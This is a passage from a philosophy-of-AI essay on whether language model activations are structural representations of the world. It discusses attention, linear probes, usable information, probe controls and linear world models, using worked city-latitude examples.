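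The difficulty for Mallory is that an operation on relations may not act on the relation that mirrors the world. An attention head compares activations only after its matrices Q and K have transformed them. Suppose both matrices extract latitude in degrees. The dot product is then 60 × 30 = 1,800 for Oslo and Cairo, and 60 × 70 = 4,200 for Oslo and Tromsø, which is at about 70 degrees north. The product for Oslo with itself is only 3,600, so a high product does not mean that two cities are close in latitude. If the matrices instead placed the cities on a circle around the origin, the dot product would be highest for the nearest cities. Attention can therefore let a model use a map, but whether a particular head does so depends on its learned matrices.

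The contrast with recurrent networks is also less clear than Mallory suggests. Suppose the stored vector contains the latitude of the last city mentioned. A unit with a positive weight on this latitude and an equal negative weight on the incoming city's latitude computes the difference between them.

Maley says that the terminology is not very important, and he agrees that a system can exploit a match only if it has a mechanism that responds to the relation. He and Mallory could therefore agree on every fact about a network, but they would still disagree about how much evidence it takes to call a set of activations a structural representation.

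### Two tests for exploitation

The requirement that a system exploit a match is unclear, and Artiga distinguishes five versions of it. The weakest is that the match helps to explain how the system uses its individual internal states. Even a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat calls meets this condition. The second requires relations between internal states to contribute to success. Bees that learn to associate yellow with nectar meet it, because the connection between two of their internal states corresponds to a connection between the colour and the food.

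The third version adds a component that responds to the relation between internal states. For example, one hypothesis about perception is that the brain represents yellowness and roundness as belonging to the same object by making the neurons for the two properties fire in synchrony, which other neurons detect. The last two versions also require the system to perform varied mathematical operations on its internal states and to use those states offline, when current sensory input is not driving them. Artiga doubts that the match between internal relations and relations in the world explains why systems at this end of the scale seem so clearly representational. The ability to plan a route to an absent goal, for instance, might explain it on its own.

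Williams proposes two tests for language models, which together come close to Artiga's third version. A model passes the *causal sensitivity* test if its later processing responds to the relation between internal states. It passes the *success relevance* test if its success at its task depends on how well that relation matches a relation in the world.

Williams cites a finding by Merullo and colleagues as possible evidence of causal sensitivity. They found that adding a particular vector can change a model's answer from a country to its capital. He notes that sensitivity to one relation would not establish sensitivity to others. For example, a model might respond to the offset between two activations but not to the distance between them. Many experiments also change only a single activation, which tests whether the model uses that activation but not whether it uses relations between activations.

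Artiga's objection to some supposed structural representations poses a problem for this test. A photoreceptor's firing rate, for example, rises with the intensity of light. We could explain the photoreceptor's success with a list that gives, for each firing rate, the intensity it stands for and its effect on other cells. The relations between firing rates don't appear on the list, and we could change them as long as each rate still stood for one intensity and had the right effect. Artiga says that those who find structural representations in neural networks have to show that performance suffers when the match between relations weakens and everything else stays intact. This is hard to do because the distance between two activations changes only if at least one of them moves, and moving it also changes what it encodes individually.

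The objection is strongest for tasks that involve one item at a time, such as naming the country a city is in. A list is a much less plausible explanation for tasks that compare items. For 1,000 cities, a list of which city in each pair is further north would need 499,500 entries, whereas a rule about differences in latitude covers every pair.

Comparisons also allow a better experiment. An experimenter could shift the activations for both Oslo and Cairo by the equivalent of ten degrees along the latitude direction. Both values would be wrong, but the difference between them would be unchanged. Suppose the model still answered that Oslo is further north, but changed its answer when the experimenter shifted only one activation far enough to reverse the order. This would be good evidence that the answer depends on the difference.

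Causal sensitivity is not sufficient either. Williams imagines that distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those neural distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies. We have to know the system's task to decide which matches are relevant.

### Words or the world

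It is unclear whether the task of a model trained only on text involves the world at all. Suppose the activations for colour words are arranged in the same way as the colours themselves. People use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words may have that arrangement too. Williams points out that the model might be exploiting a match with these statistics, in which case the match with the colours would be a side effect.

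Bender and Koller illustrated a version of this worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. It can send sensible replies about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut, and Bender and Koller conclude that it does not know what the word means.

Some philosophers hold that language models are models of text. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that they model their training corpus. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that they represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct. Both claims are about what a language model as a whole is a model of, and are compatible with its internal states representing other things. A good model of travel writing could contain states that represent latitude,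 because latitude helps predict what travel writers say about the weather. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the internal states themselves meet key conditions set by several theories of representation, including structural ones.

Williams shows that whether a model has succeeded or failed depends on how its task is described. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to answer correctly, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

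Williams chooses between the descriptions by looking at what caused the behaviour to become established, as Shea proposed in a 2018 book. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but they have kept this habit because such things were usually nutritious, so the frog's task is to catch food. Training establishes a language model's behaviour. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model according to how well it predicted the next token, whether or not the text was true. Williams concludes that the task of a model with no further training is to produce probable text. Many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the model further. Williams argues that this stage reinforces answers partly because they are true or otherwise appropriate,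 so the task can include getting facts right.

A model whose task is to predict text might represent the world in order to do so. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out the right capital and then replace it with a plausible mistake. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring from the training objective that a model does nothing except predict tokens.

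However, the difference Williams sees between the two stages of training is probably one of degree. He argues that in pretraining, truth only correlates with what the algorithm rewards, but the same is true of human feedback, since raters who had not heard about Kraków would approve of the answer "Warsaw". One could reply that raters often prefer an answer because they have checked that it is true, but similarly, people wrote "Warsaw" in the training texts because Warsaw was the capital. In both stages, the facts affect the training signal through human judgement.

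In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that language models are connected to the world indirectly, through text written by people who live in it. We also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through long chains of books and instruments. But for an internal state to represent something in the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that training selected the state because the information it carried contributed to success. They think fine-tuning for accuracy can do this, and more tentatively that pretraining can too, especially in restricted domains such as board games.

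Williams also describes an experiment that could test whether relations between activations represent relations between words or relations in the world. It uses cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". An experimenter could adjust the activations to match the true relations between countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word statistics instead, and see which change improves performance more. Performance would mean assigning high probability to the words people actually write for a model with only pretraining, and giving true answers for one trained on human feedback.

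Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023 when they pushed activations away from a city's true location and found that models became worse at naming its country. Williams notes that they did not test the rival structure, and that they scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had only been pretrained.

The main weakness of the proposed experiment is that researchers can summarise which words occur together in many ways, and a model that does not follow one summary may follow another. A summary that captures more of the geographical information in the text will also resemble the actual geography more closely, which makes it harder to find cases where the two differ.

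Either way, the dispute is about what the activations represent. If the model uses an ordered match between its activations and word statistics, it has a structural representation of word statistics, which is just as analog as a map of cities would be.

### Where the relation could be

So far, "a relation between activations" has covered several different things. The relation could hold in at least three places.

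| Place | Example | Are both sides present at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Between activations from different prompts | "Oslo" in one prompt and "Cairo" in another | No |
| Between tokens of one prompt | "Oslo" and "Cairo" in a question about which is further north | Yes, and attention can compare them |
| Inside one activation | The two latitudes, encoded along different directions at the last token of the question | Yes, and a weighted sum can subtract one from the other |

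The maps researchers publish usually combine activations from separate prompts, one for each city. The model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so the whole map exists only in the researcher's data. On a paper map, by contrast, all the dots are present together, and a reader can measure the distance between any two.

For Maley, it should not matter that the activations come from separate prompts. The column in a thermometer has only one height at a time, but its heights still form an analog representation because of how they vary with temperature. It does matter for Shea, because activations from separate prompts are like separate bee dances, so a map assembled from them is evidence of an organised family of activations. The map also suggests that the model could represent the relation between two cities when both appear in one prompt, but it does not establish this. The activations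 may be different when the cities appear together, and the attention heads may not use latitude.

Place cells show that the whole map need not be active at once. These are neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, and each is most active when the animal is at a particular location. As a rat walks around, different cells become active in turn. Shea nevertheless regards the system as a plausible case of structural representation, because before the rat sets off, chains of place cells fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes. When one cell activates the next, that represents the second location as near the first, and the rat can select the shortest route by selecting the shortest chain.

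The tendency of place cells to activate each other matches distance on the ground, so the cells don't have to be arranged like a map, either. According to Artiga, neighbouring place cells are no more likely to represent neighbouring places than any other two cells, or at most slightly more likely within small clusters.

A language model that writes out a route city by city might similarly choose the next city based on how its activations for the cities are related, since attention still has access to the earlier ones. To establish this, researchers would have to change the relation and see whether the route changed.

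One side of the relation could also be stored permanently. Artiga describes how some insects find their way back to food by remembering how the scene looked from there and comparing this memory with what they currently see. The difference between the two indicates how far they still have to go. A transformer also compares activations with stored vectors, because each feed-forward unit takes the dot product of the current activation with its input weights. If a unit's weights resembled the activation for Cairo, the unit could respond more strongly to cities near Cairo, even when the prompt mentioned only one city. The arrangement of activations from separate prompts would then affect processing, even though those activations never occur together. Whether this would be structural representation in Shea's sense depends on whether the weights represent Cairo. If they don't, the unit only detects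 one region of the map.

A single activation could come closest to a paper map, because it can encode many items at once. The best-known candidate is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes can recover the board state from its activations. When researchers changed the internal state for one square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. Millière and Buckner conclude that Othello-GPT seems to be a paradigm case of a system that exploits a structural correspondence.

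The experiment shows that the model uses what it encodes about individual squares. But the result would be the same if the model encoded the board as a list of 64 separate entries, one for each square. Evidence for a structural representation of the board would also have to show that the model uses a relation among the entries that matches a relation among the squares, such as adjacency. Millière and Buckner also report later research suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. Such rules could work from a list of separate entries.

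## Information that is explicit and information that must be computed

A list of 64 squares need not specify which squares are adjacent, but a system with the list could work this out. Similarly, many relations may follow from what an activation encodes without being directly readable from it. Premise 2 counts information as explicit if a simple probe recovers it, so the premise depends on where we draw the line between explicit information and information that a system still has to compute.

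### Speed of access

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed that whether information is explicit depends on how quickly a system can access it. In his example, the expression ∛125 determines the number 5, but someone has to do arithmetic to find it. Kirsh describes computation in general as a process of making implicit information explicit.

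Our intuitions about explicitness come mostly from written words. A word has a definite place on the page and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when it is moved, and is immediately clear to anyone who knows the language. As Steiner explains in *Mental Explicitness* (2005), Kirsh doubted that mental representations have all these properties and replaced them with conditions on processing. The most important is that the system can read a symbol in constant time, meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the size of the problem. Opening a book at a known page takes roughly constant time, but finding a quotation by leafing through takes longer in a longer book.

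Hadley (1995) objected in *The “explicit-implicit” distinction* that this condition is far too strict, because it excludes almost all natural-language sentences. People generally need more time to understand a long sentence than a short one, so even "Paris is north of Lyon" might not count as an explicit representation of where Paris is.

For transformers, the constant-time condition has the opposite fault. In a model with 80 layers, the 40 layers after layer 40 apply a fixed number of successive steps. The model therefore takes constant time to extract any information it gets from a layer-40 activation before choosing the next token, and all of that information would count as explicit. For transformers, a useful criterion must depend on the number of steps, and the strictest version allows only one.

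Steiner's main objection is that information can be easy to access without being present. If easy access were enough, facts stored in a network's weights would be explicit even while the network was not using them, and a model processing a soup recipe would explicitly represent the latitude of Cairo. For information to be explicit, Steiner requires a distinct physical structure that has the function of carrying that content at that moment. Two such structures may share some units but not all.

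This last requirement is hard to apply to activations. A model might use all 8,192 coordinates for both latitude and longitude, but a harmless rotation of the space could give each quantity its own coordinate. Whether the two structures are distinct would then depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. It makes more sense to treat directions as the structures.

*Explicitness with psychological ground* proposes a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. For activations, this could mean that information must be present in the current activation to be explicit, and is more explicit the less computation a reader needs to extract it.

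### What a single neuron could read

Neuroscientists often count information as explicit if it can be read out in one step. Some apply the term to information that is linearly decodable from a pattern of neural activity, because a single neuron that receives input from enough of the pattern could read it out (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*). Kriegeskorte and Douglas also allow some simple nonlinear readers, such as a unit that responds more strongly the closer the pattern is to a stored example.

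In vision, for example, a linear decoder could use activity in the retina to distinguish one particular photograph of a cat from one particular photograph of a dog, because the two images produce different patterns. It would fail on new photographs, because the retinal patterns for cats and dogs are too entangled for a linear decoder to separate. Yet the retina must carry enough information to tell cats from dogs, since later stages of the visual system use its output to make the distinction explicit.

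However, a linear decoder may not reflect what the rest of the system can extract. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that it can be too weak or too powerful. Single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, so they may extract information that a weighted sum cannot. But each neuron receives input from only a small share of the others, so it may not have access to a weighted sum over the whole population. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) also raise the concern that linear decoders are too weak for language models, because the vast majority of the steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear.

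Sparse connections are less of a problem in a standard transformer, because every feed-forward unit receives input from every coordinate of the residual stream. An attention head is more limited, because its matrices compress the activation to a much shorter vector, typically about a hundred numbers, before the head compares it with anything.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish two purposes for decoders. One is to measure how much information a brain area carries about something. A powerful decoder suits this purpose, but any decoder's score is only a lower bound, since a better one might recover more. The other is to model how the brain itself reads the information. Researchers then deliberately restrict the decoder, and the restriction is a hypothesis about how the brain can read the information. Testing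 that hypothesis requires separate evidence about the brain, because a good decoding score shows only what the decoder can read.

### Total information and usable information

Measuring how much information an activation contains does not remove the need to choose a reader. By the data processing inequality, processing a prompt cannot add information about what it names. Suppose a prompt names one of eight equally likely cities, all at different latitudes. The name provides the three bits needed to identify the city, and the city determines the latitude. The weights are the same for every prompt, so they cannot add information about which city the prompt names. Whatever a late layer contains was therefore already available from the prompt and the weights. Even a network with random weights would usually give the eight names different activations and preserve all three bits.

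Processing can change a state's specificity, which is Pohl and colleagues' term for the share of the state's variation that concerns a particular feature. Suppose four of the eight cities are in the northern hemisphere. The name carries three bits, one of which is about the hemisphere, so its specificity is 1/3. A later state that differed only by hemisphere would still carry one bit about it, but its specificity would be 1. Higher specificity isn't what makes information explicit, because a linear probe can read the hemisphere perfectly well from an activation that encodes many other things.

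Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader into the measure of information. They start with a family V of allowed readers. Each reader f takes an input x and assigns a probability, or a probability density, to every possible answer y. Its loss on an example is −log f\[x](y), which is small if it gave the correct answer a high probability. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/8 costs three bits and a probability of 1 costs nothing. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without seeing the input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

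I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals the ordinary mutual information between X and Y. In the example of the eight cities, a reader with no input can do no better than give each latitude a probability of 1/8, which leaves three bits of uncertainty. An unrestricted reader can use the name to remove all of that uncertainty, so the name gives that reader three bits of usable information, but it might give a more limited reader none.

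Xu and colleagues use encryption to show that computation can increase usable information. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message and knows the public key has all the information needed to recover the original, given unlimited computing power. But for a reader who understands ordinary language and cannot break the code, the message contains almost no usable information about the sender's plans until it is decrypted. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better. The inequality concerns total information, and decryption makes existing information more usable without increasing the total.

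V-information also gives a precise meaning to R², the usual score of a linear probe. Xu and colleagues prove that if the readers are linear functions that predict the centre of a bell curve of a certain fixed width, V-information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the quantity. The invented activations for Oslo, Cairo and Quito from the first section illustrate this if we treat the probe there as the best linear one. Always guessing 30 degrees gives an average squared error of 600, which is the variance. The probe reduces this error to 8. The V-information is the difference, 592, which equals 600 times the probe's R² of about 0.987.

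One can also calculate this quantity for each example separately, and as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, the result can be negative. For Oslo, the squared error falls from 900 to 4, a gain of 896. For Cairo, the average is exactly right, so using the activation makes the estimate worse, and the value is 0 − 4 = −4. A good overall score therefore doesn't mean the activation helps the reader for every city.

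### Two bits and whether they differ

The simplest case of information that is present but not linearly readable needs only two bits. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for a city in the northern hemisphere and −1 for one in the southern, and the second is +1 for the eastern hemisphere and −1 for the western. A linear reader can get either bit from one coordinate, but it can't determine whether the two coordinates have different signs, a function called exclusive or (XOR).

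A linear reader computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers "different" if the result is positive. It would need a positive result for (1, −1) and (−1, 1):

w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives 2b > 0. It would also need a negative result for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two inequalities gives 2b < 0. Since b cannot be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works.

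If the four combinations are equally common, the activation contains one bit of total information about the answer. For a probe that turns a weighted sum into a probability, the usable information is zero, because the best it can do is assign 50% every time. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. Accuracy can be misleading here, because a straight line can still put three of the four points on the correct side. A probe with 75% accuracy might therefore seem to have found a weak representation of XOR, even though no weighted sum can recover it.

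Adding a third coordinate equal to the product x₁x₂ solves the problem. The product is +1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ, so a linear reader needs only this coordinate. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, while the total stays at one bit because the first two coordinates already determine the third.

One feed-forward block can compute this product with two units that each output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. One unit's weighted sum is x₁ + x₂ and the other's is −x₁ − x₂. Their outputs add up to 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives the product. A single feed-forward block can therefore compute XOR, even though a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ cannot.

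### Locations and distances

Suppose a model has just processed a question about two cities, and the activation at the last token contains the coordinates of both in linearly readable form. A weighted sum can subtract one latitude from the other to give how much further north the first city is, but it cannot give the distance between the cities from these coordinates.

If two cities lie on the same road, one at kilometre 0 and the other at kilometre 10, they are 10 km apart, and they still are if they swap places. Halfway between these two arrangements, both cities are at kilometre 5 and the distance between them is zero. A linear function that gave 10 for both arrangements would have to give their average, also 10, for the halfway case. A linear function therefore cannot compute distance, even in one dimension, because distance ignores the direction of the difference in position.

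A dot product is enough to find the distance between two points on a globe. Let **u** and **v** be arrows of length 1 from the centre of the earth towards two cities. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so a higher dot product always means that the cities are closer. Multiplying the angle (in radians) by the earth's radius gives the distance along the surface. For Oslo and Cairo, the dot product is about 0.84, which gives an angle of about 33 degrees and a distance of about 3,650 km. For Oslo and Quito, it is close to zero, which gives about 90 degrees and 10,000 km.

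On a flat map, the lengths of the vectors matter too, because

|**u** − **v**|² = |**u**|² + |**v**|² − 2 **u**·**v**

Suppose one city is at (1, 0). Its dot product with another city at the same point is 1, and so is its dot product with a city at (1, 5), which is 5 units away. Adding the squared lengths of each pair and subtracting twice their dot product gives the correct squared distances, 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the first pair and 1 + 26 − 2 = 25 for the second.

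An attention head could still find the city nearest to a point **u** on a flat map if an earlier layer had computed the squared length of each city's position and stored it in the activation. The query would contain 2**u** and −1, and the key for a city at **v** would contain **v** and |**v**|². Their dot product is 2**u**·**v** − |**v**|², which equals |**u**|² − |**u** − **v**|². The |**u**|² term is the same for every city, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output, so the nearest city gets the most weight.

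A feed-forward block can compute the distance between two cities from an activation that contains both positions. Along a single road, two units are enough, one for positive differences in position and one for negative differences. On a flat map, the block can measure how far apart the cities are along several directions, ignoring the sign, and add up the results. Four evenly spaced directions, which need eight units, give the distance to within about 4% after rescaling. Suppose the cities are 3 km apart from west to east and 4 km apart from south to north. The four measurements are 3, 4, 4.95 and 0.71, which add up to 12.66. Dividing by the rescaling constant, 2.51, gives 5.04 km, and the true distance is 5 km.

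A set of activations can therefore make locations explicit while leaving distances for the model to compute, even though the locations determine every distance. Calling activations "relationally explicit" requires specifying the relation as well as the reader. For example, if a weighted sum can recover the latitude of each of two cities, a weighted sum can also recover which city is further north, but it may not be able to recover which is closer to a third city.

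### Carrying information, being usable and being used

Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, found that these fields use "representation" in three main ways, which they call levels.

At Level 1, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. By this standard, a heart rate represents excitement, and a language model's first layer represents the latitude of every city in the prompt. Level 1 is useful for studying what happens to information as it passes through a system, but a state at this level cannot misrepresent anything. For example, if electrical outlets and faces produced the same activity in a brain area, we could only conclude that the activity represented "a face or an outlet".

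At Level 2, the information also has to be useful for the system's goals, in a format the system can use, or both. For example, object identity in the retina is useful to an animal but not yet in a usable format. For a rat in a maze, the texture of the walls might be easy to decode but irrelevant to finding the exit. Linear probes belong at this level. Baker and colleagues mention a study of an image classifier whose only task was to name an object's category. The object's pose was linearly decodable from the intermediate layers but not from the input or the output, so usable information can appear partway through a network and later disappear.

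Another Level 2 method is representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by the distances between their internal states for each pair of inputs. Baker and colleagues note that these distances are enough to predict how well a linear decoder can separate any two groups of the inputs. The distances determine the arrangement of the points except for its position and orientation, and a linear decoder can adjust its weights to allow for those. However, a linear probe's accuracy does not determine the distances. A probe may read latitude accurately even if the distances between whole activations follow geography only loosely, as with Oslo, Cairo and Quito in the first section.

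Level 3 requires the system to use the state, and the usual evidence for this is an intervention. For example, when researchers stimulated neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion, monkeys' judgements shifted towards that direction. Baker and colleagues apply the same standard to large language models, where an internal state that correlates with a concept reaches Level 3 only if changing it predictably alters the output. Exploiting a structural match also belongs at this level, but it requires more, since the system has to use the relation between states.

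Evidence can meet one level without meeting the levels below it. For example, an experiment may show that a system uses a state without revealing the format of the information. Researchers have known for decades that certain cells in a frog's brain help it catch prey, but they still disagree about what those cells represent and how. Similarly, if changing the encoded position of a city altered a model's answers about distance, we would know that the model used the position, but not whether the distance was already explicit or later layers had computed it.

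### Readers inside a transformer

Whether information counts as explicit depends on what reads it, so the choice of reader needs a justification. The whole rest of the network is too powerful a reader, because the later layers can extract everything the model will eventually compute from its first layer, just as someone with the key can read an encrypted file. By that standard, nothing would be left to compute. A fairer choice is a single component of the model, acting once, and a transformer has three obvious candidates.

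The final output map is the closest match to a linear probe, because each of its scores is a weighted sum of the last activation's coordinates. (Most models rescale an activation before this step, and before each attention or feed-forward step, so even the output map is slightly nonlinear.) But its weights are fixed, with one set for each vocabulary item, while a researcher's probe can use any weights. A probe can therefore recover latitude from the last layer even if none of the output map's weighted sums corresponds to latitude.

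An attention head's weights depend on dot products, so the head can respond to relations between tokens, such as the distance between two cities in different parts of the prompt. The distance affects the head's output only through the proportions in which the head mixes information from different tokens, so later layers that need the distance have to infer it from the mixture.

A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP layer, for multilayer perceptron) reads one activation at a time. Each of its units begins with a weighted sum, so a linear probe is a reasonable model of what one unit receives. The whole layer, with enough units, could approximate almost any function of the activation, including a lookup table with one unit for each city. Saying that one MLP layer can read something is therefore not very informative unless we also say how many units it needs. XOR takes two, and a table for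 1,000 cities might take 1,000. Ivanova and colleagues describe a related approach for probes, which measures how complex the mapping has to be instead of setting a fixed limit on its complexity.

| Information | Weighted sum of one activation | One attention head, comparing two tokens | One MLP layer reading one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in latitude, with its sign | yes | yes | yes |
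| Whether two bits differ | no | yes | yes, with two units |
| Which cities are closer on a globe | no | yes | approximately |
| Which cities are closer on a flat map | no | yes, if the activations include squared lengths | approximately, with eight units for an error of about 4% |

In the first and third columns, the activation contains information about both items. In the second column, each token contains information about one item, and "yes" means the head can use the relation to set its weights.

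The table shows what each type of component could read with suitable weights, so it is a guide to usability in the sense of Level 2. The heads and layers of a trained model may not have those weights, even if a probe can read the locations clearly from the same activations.

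## What a successful linear probe shows

Papers that use linear probes usually appeal to the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. On this view, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized, an activation is a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when researchers noticed that a network's vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the same way as its vectors for "man" and "woman".

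In their survey of the hypothesis, Lee and colleagues count 612 papers that had used the term by the end of 2025. They separate a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, one type of recurrent network stores the positions of tokens in concentric layers. Nothing could refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

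Researchers can test a claim about one feature in one model, but even then "the model represents it linearly" can mean three things:

1. The property is *linearly decodable*, so that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers it.
2. The property lies along a *main direction of variation*, so that it accounts for much of the difference among activations.
3. The model *uses* the direction in its later processing.

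Suppose a model stores the values 0, 1 and 2 as the activations (0, 0), (1, 100) and (2, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers all three values exactly, so the value is linearly decodable. But nearly all the variation is in the second coordinate, so the activation for 0 is much closer to the activation for 2 (2 units away) than to the activation for 1 (just over 100 units away).

The probe's score would be the same whether later layers used the first coordinate, the second or neither. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a parallel from human vision, where an object's category can be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize the object.

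### Controls on the probe

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned to compute the property, with little help from the activations. This was a serious worry when many researchers used small neural networks as probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure it. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every occurrence of "dog" might count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They called this a *control task*. The random tags follow no pattern, so the probe has to memorize the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

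The linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorize.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the correct tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed. They both train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. A tag to which the probe gave probability p takes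 −log₂ p bits to send, so if the tags follow a simple pattern, the probe predicts well after a few batches and the whole message is short. On one layer of ELMo, a probe with two hidden layers had fairly close accuracies on the real tags (97.5%) and the random ones (91.9%), but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515.

Researchers now treat such controls as a minimum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, still presents selectivity as the way to interpret a probe's accuracy, and *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. The controls have also become more specific. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in a model's reasoning, so a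 probe cannot succeed just by recognizing the position.

However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random tag, so the activations carry the information the probe needs.

For quantities such as latitude, tests on held-out cities already guard against memorization. But neither these tests nor the choice of a simple probe shows that the pattern the probe finds is one of the main ways the network organizes cities. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the general point that a probe's simplicity is not enough to justify an inference.

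### Linear readout from random networks

Kutluozen and colleagues extend the worry from the probe to the network. They point out that a linear probe can accurately read almost any smooth property of the input even from a network that has random weights and has learned nothing, if the network is wide enough.

To see why, suppose each unit in the network computes a wave with a random direction and frequency across the space of inputs. No single wave resembles the property of interest, but a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth function. In the proof, the property equals an average over all the random units that the network might have contained, with a suitable coefficient for each. A real network contains only a random sample of d of them. Averaging over the sample gives an estimate whose expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d, much as a larger opinion poll gives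 a more accurate result. For k properties, suitable weights exist with a total squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

Here K is the largest output a unit can have, and R measures how complicated the property is as a function of the input. If K and R both equal 1, then 4,000 units are enough for two properties with an error of 0.01 and a probability of 95%.

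How much this threatens a probing result depends on R. As a dolphin moves across a picture, the pixels change in a regular way, so its position is a fairly simple function of the image. A city's latitude has no such simple relation to the letters in its name, so weights that recover it from a random network, if they exist, would have to fit each city separately, and a probe trained on other cities could not find them. At most, the probe could use patterns in the names, such as the endings "-grad" and "-ville". Accurate latitudes for held-out cities are therefore better evidence that the network has learned something than accurate positions from pictures. The threat is greater for properties that are simple functions of the prompt's text, such as how many digits a number has.

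### Predicting the activations from the world

Even if the network has learned a property, the property may account for very little of what its activations contain. Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter standard, which they call a *linear world model*. A network meets it for a set of factors, such as the positions of the objects in a scene, if its activations have the form

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + e(x)

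where f(x) is the activation for input x, z(x) lists the factors (rescaled to be uncorrelated and have a variance of one), W is a matrix, μ is a constant vector, and e(x) is everything left over. The remainder has to be uncorrelated with the factors, and its size, measured by its mean square, may be at most σ² times the variance that the factors produce. If σ² is zero, the activations are an exact flat image of the factors, so two factors would give a flat sheet in activation space. A linear probe could read the factors just as well if the sheet were strongly curved in directions that the probe ignores.

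They propose three tests. *Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around and fits the best linear prediction of the activations from the factors. Its score, reverse R², is the share of the activations' total variance that this prediction accounts for. With the values 0, 1 and 2 stored at (0, 0), (1, 100) and (2, 0), the first coordinate equals the value and has a variance of 2/3. The second has a variance of about 2,222 and no linear relation to the value. Reverse R² is therefore

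0.667 / (0.667 + 2,222.2) ≈ 0.0003

while the ordinary, forward R² is 1.

Reverse R² can also be low because there are too few factors to account for the variance in the activations. The linear image of r independent factors has at most r dimensions, so the score cannot exceed the share of variance in the r directions along which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse R² as a fraction of this ceiling. In the three-point example the ceiling is 0.9997, so the number of factors does not explain the low score.

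*Spectral concentration* uses only those r main directions. It rescales them to have equal variance and measures how much of each, on average, is a linear function of the factors. In the three-point example, the only main direction is the second coordinate, and spectral concentration is zero.

The third test is *transfer*. A researcher trains a probe under one condition, such as one style of drawing, and tests it under another.

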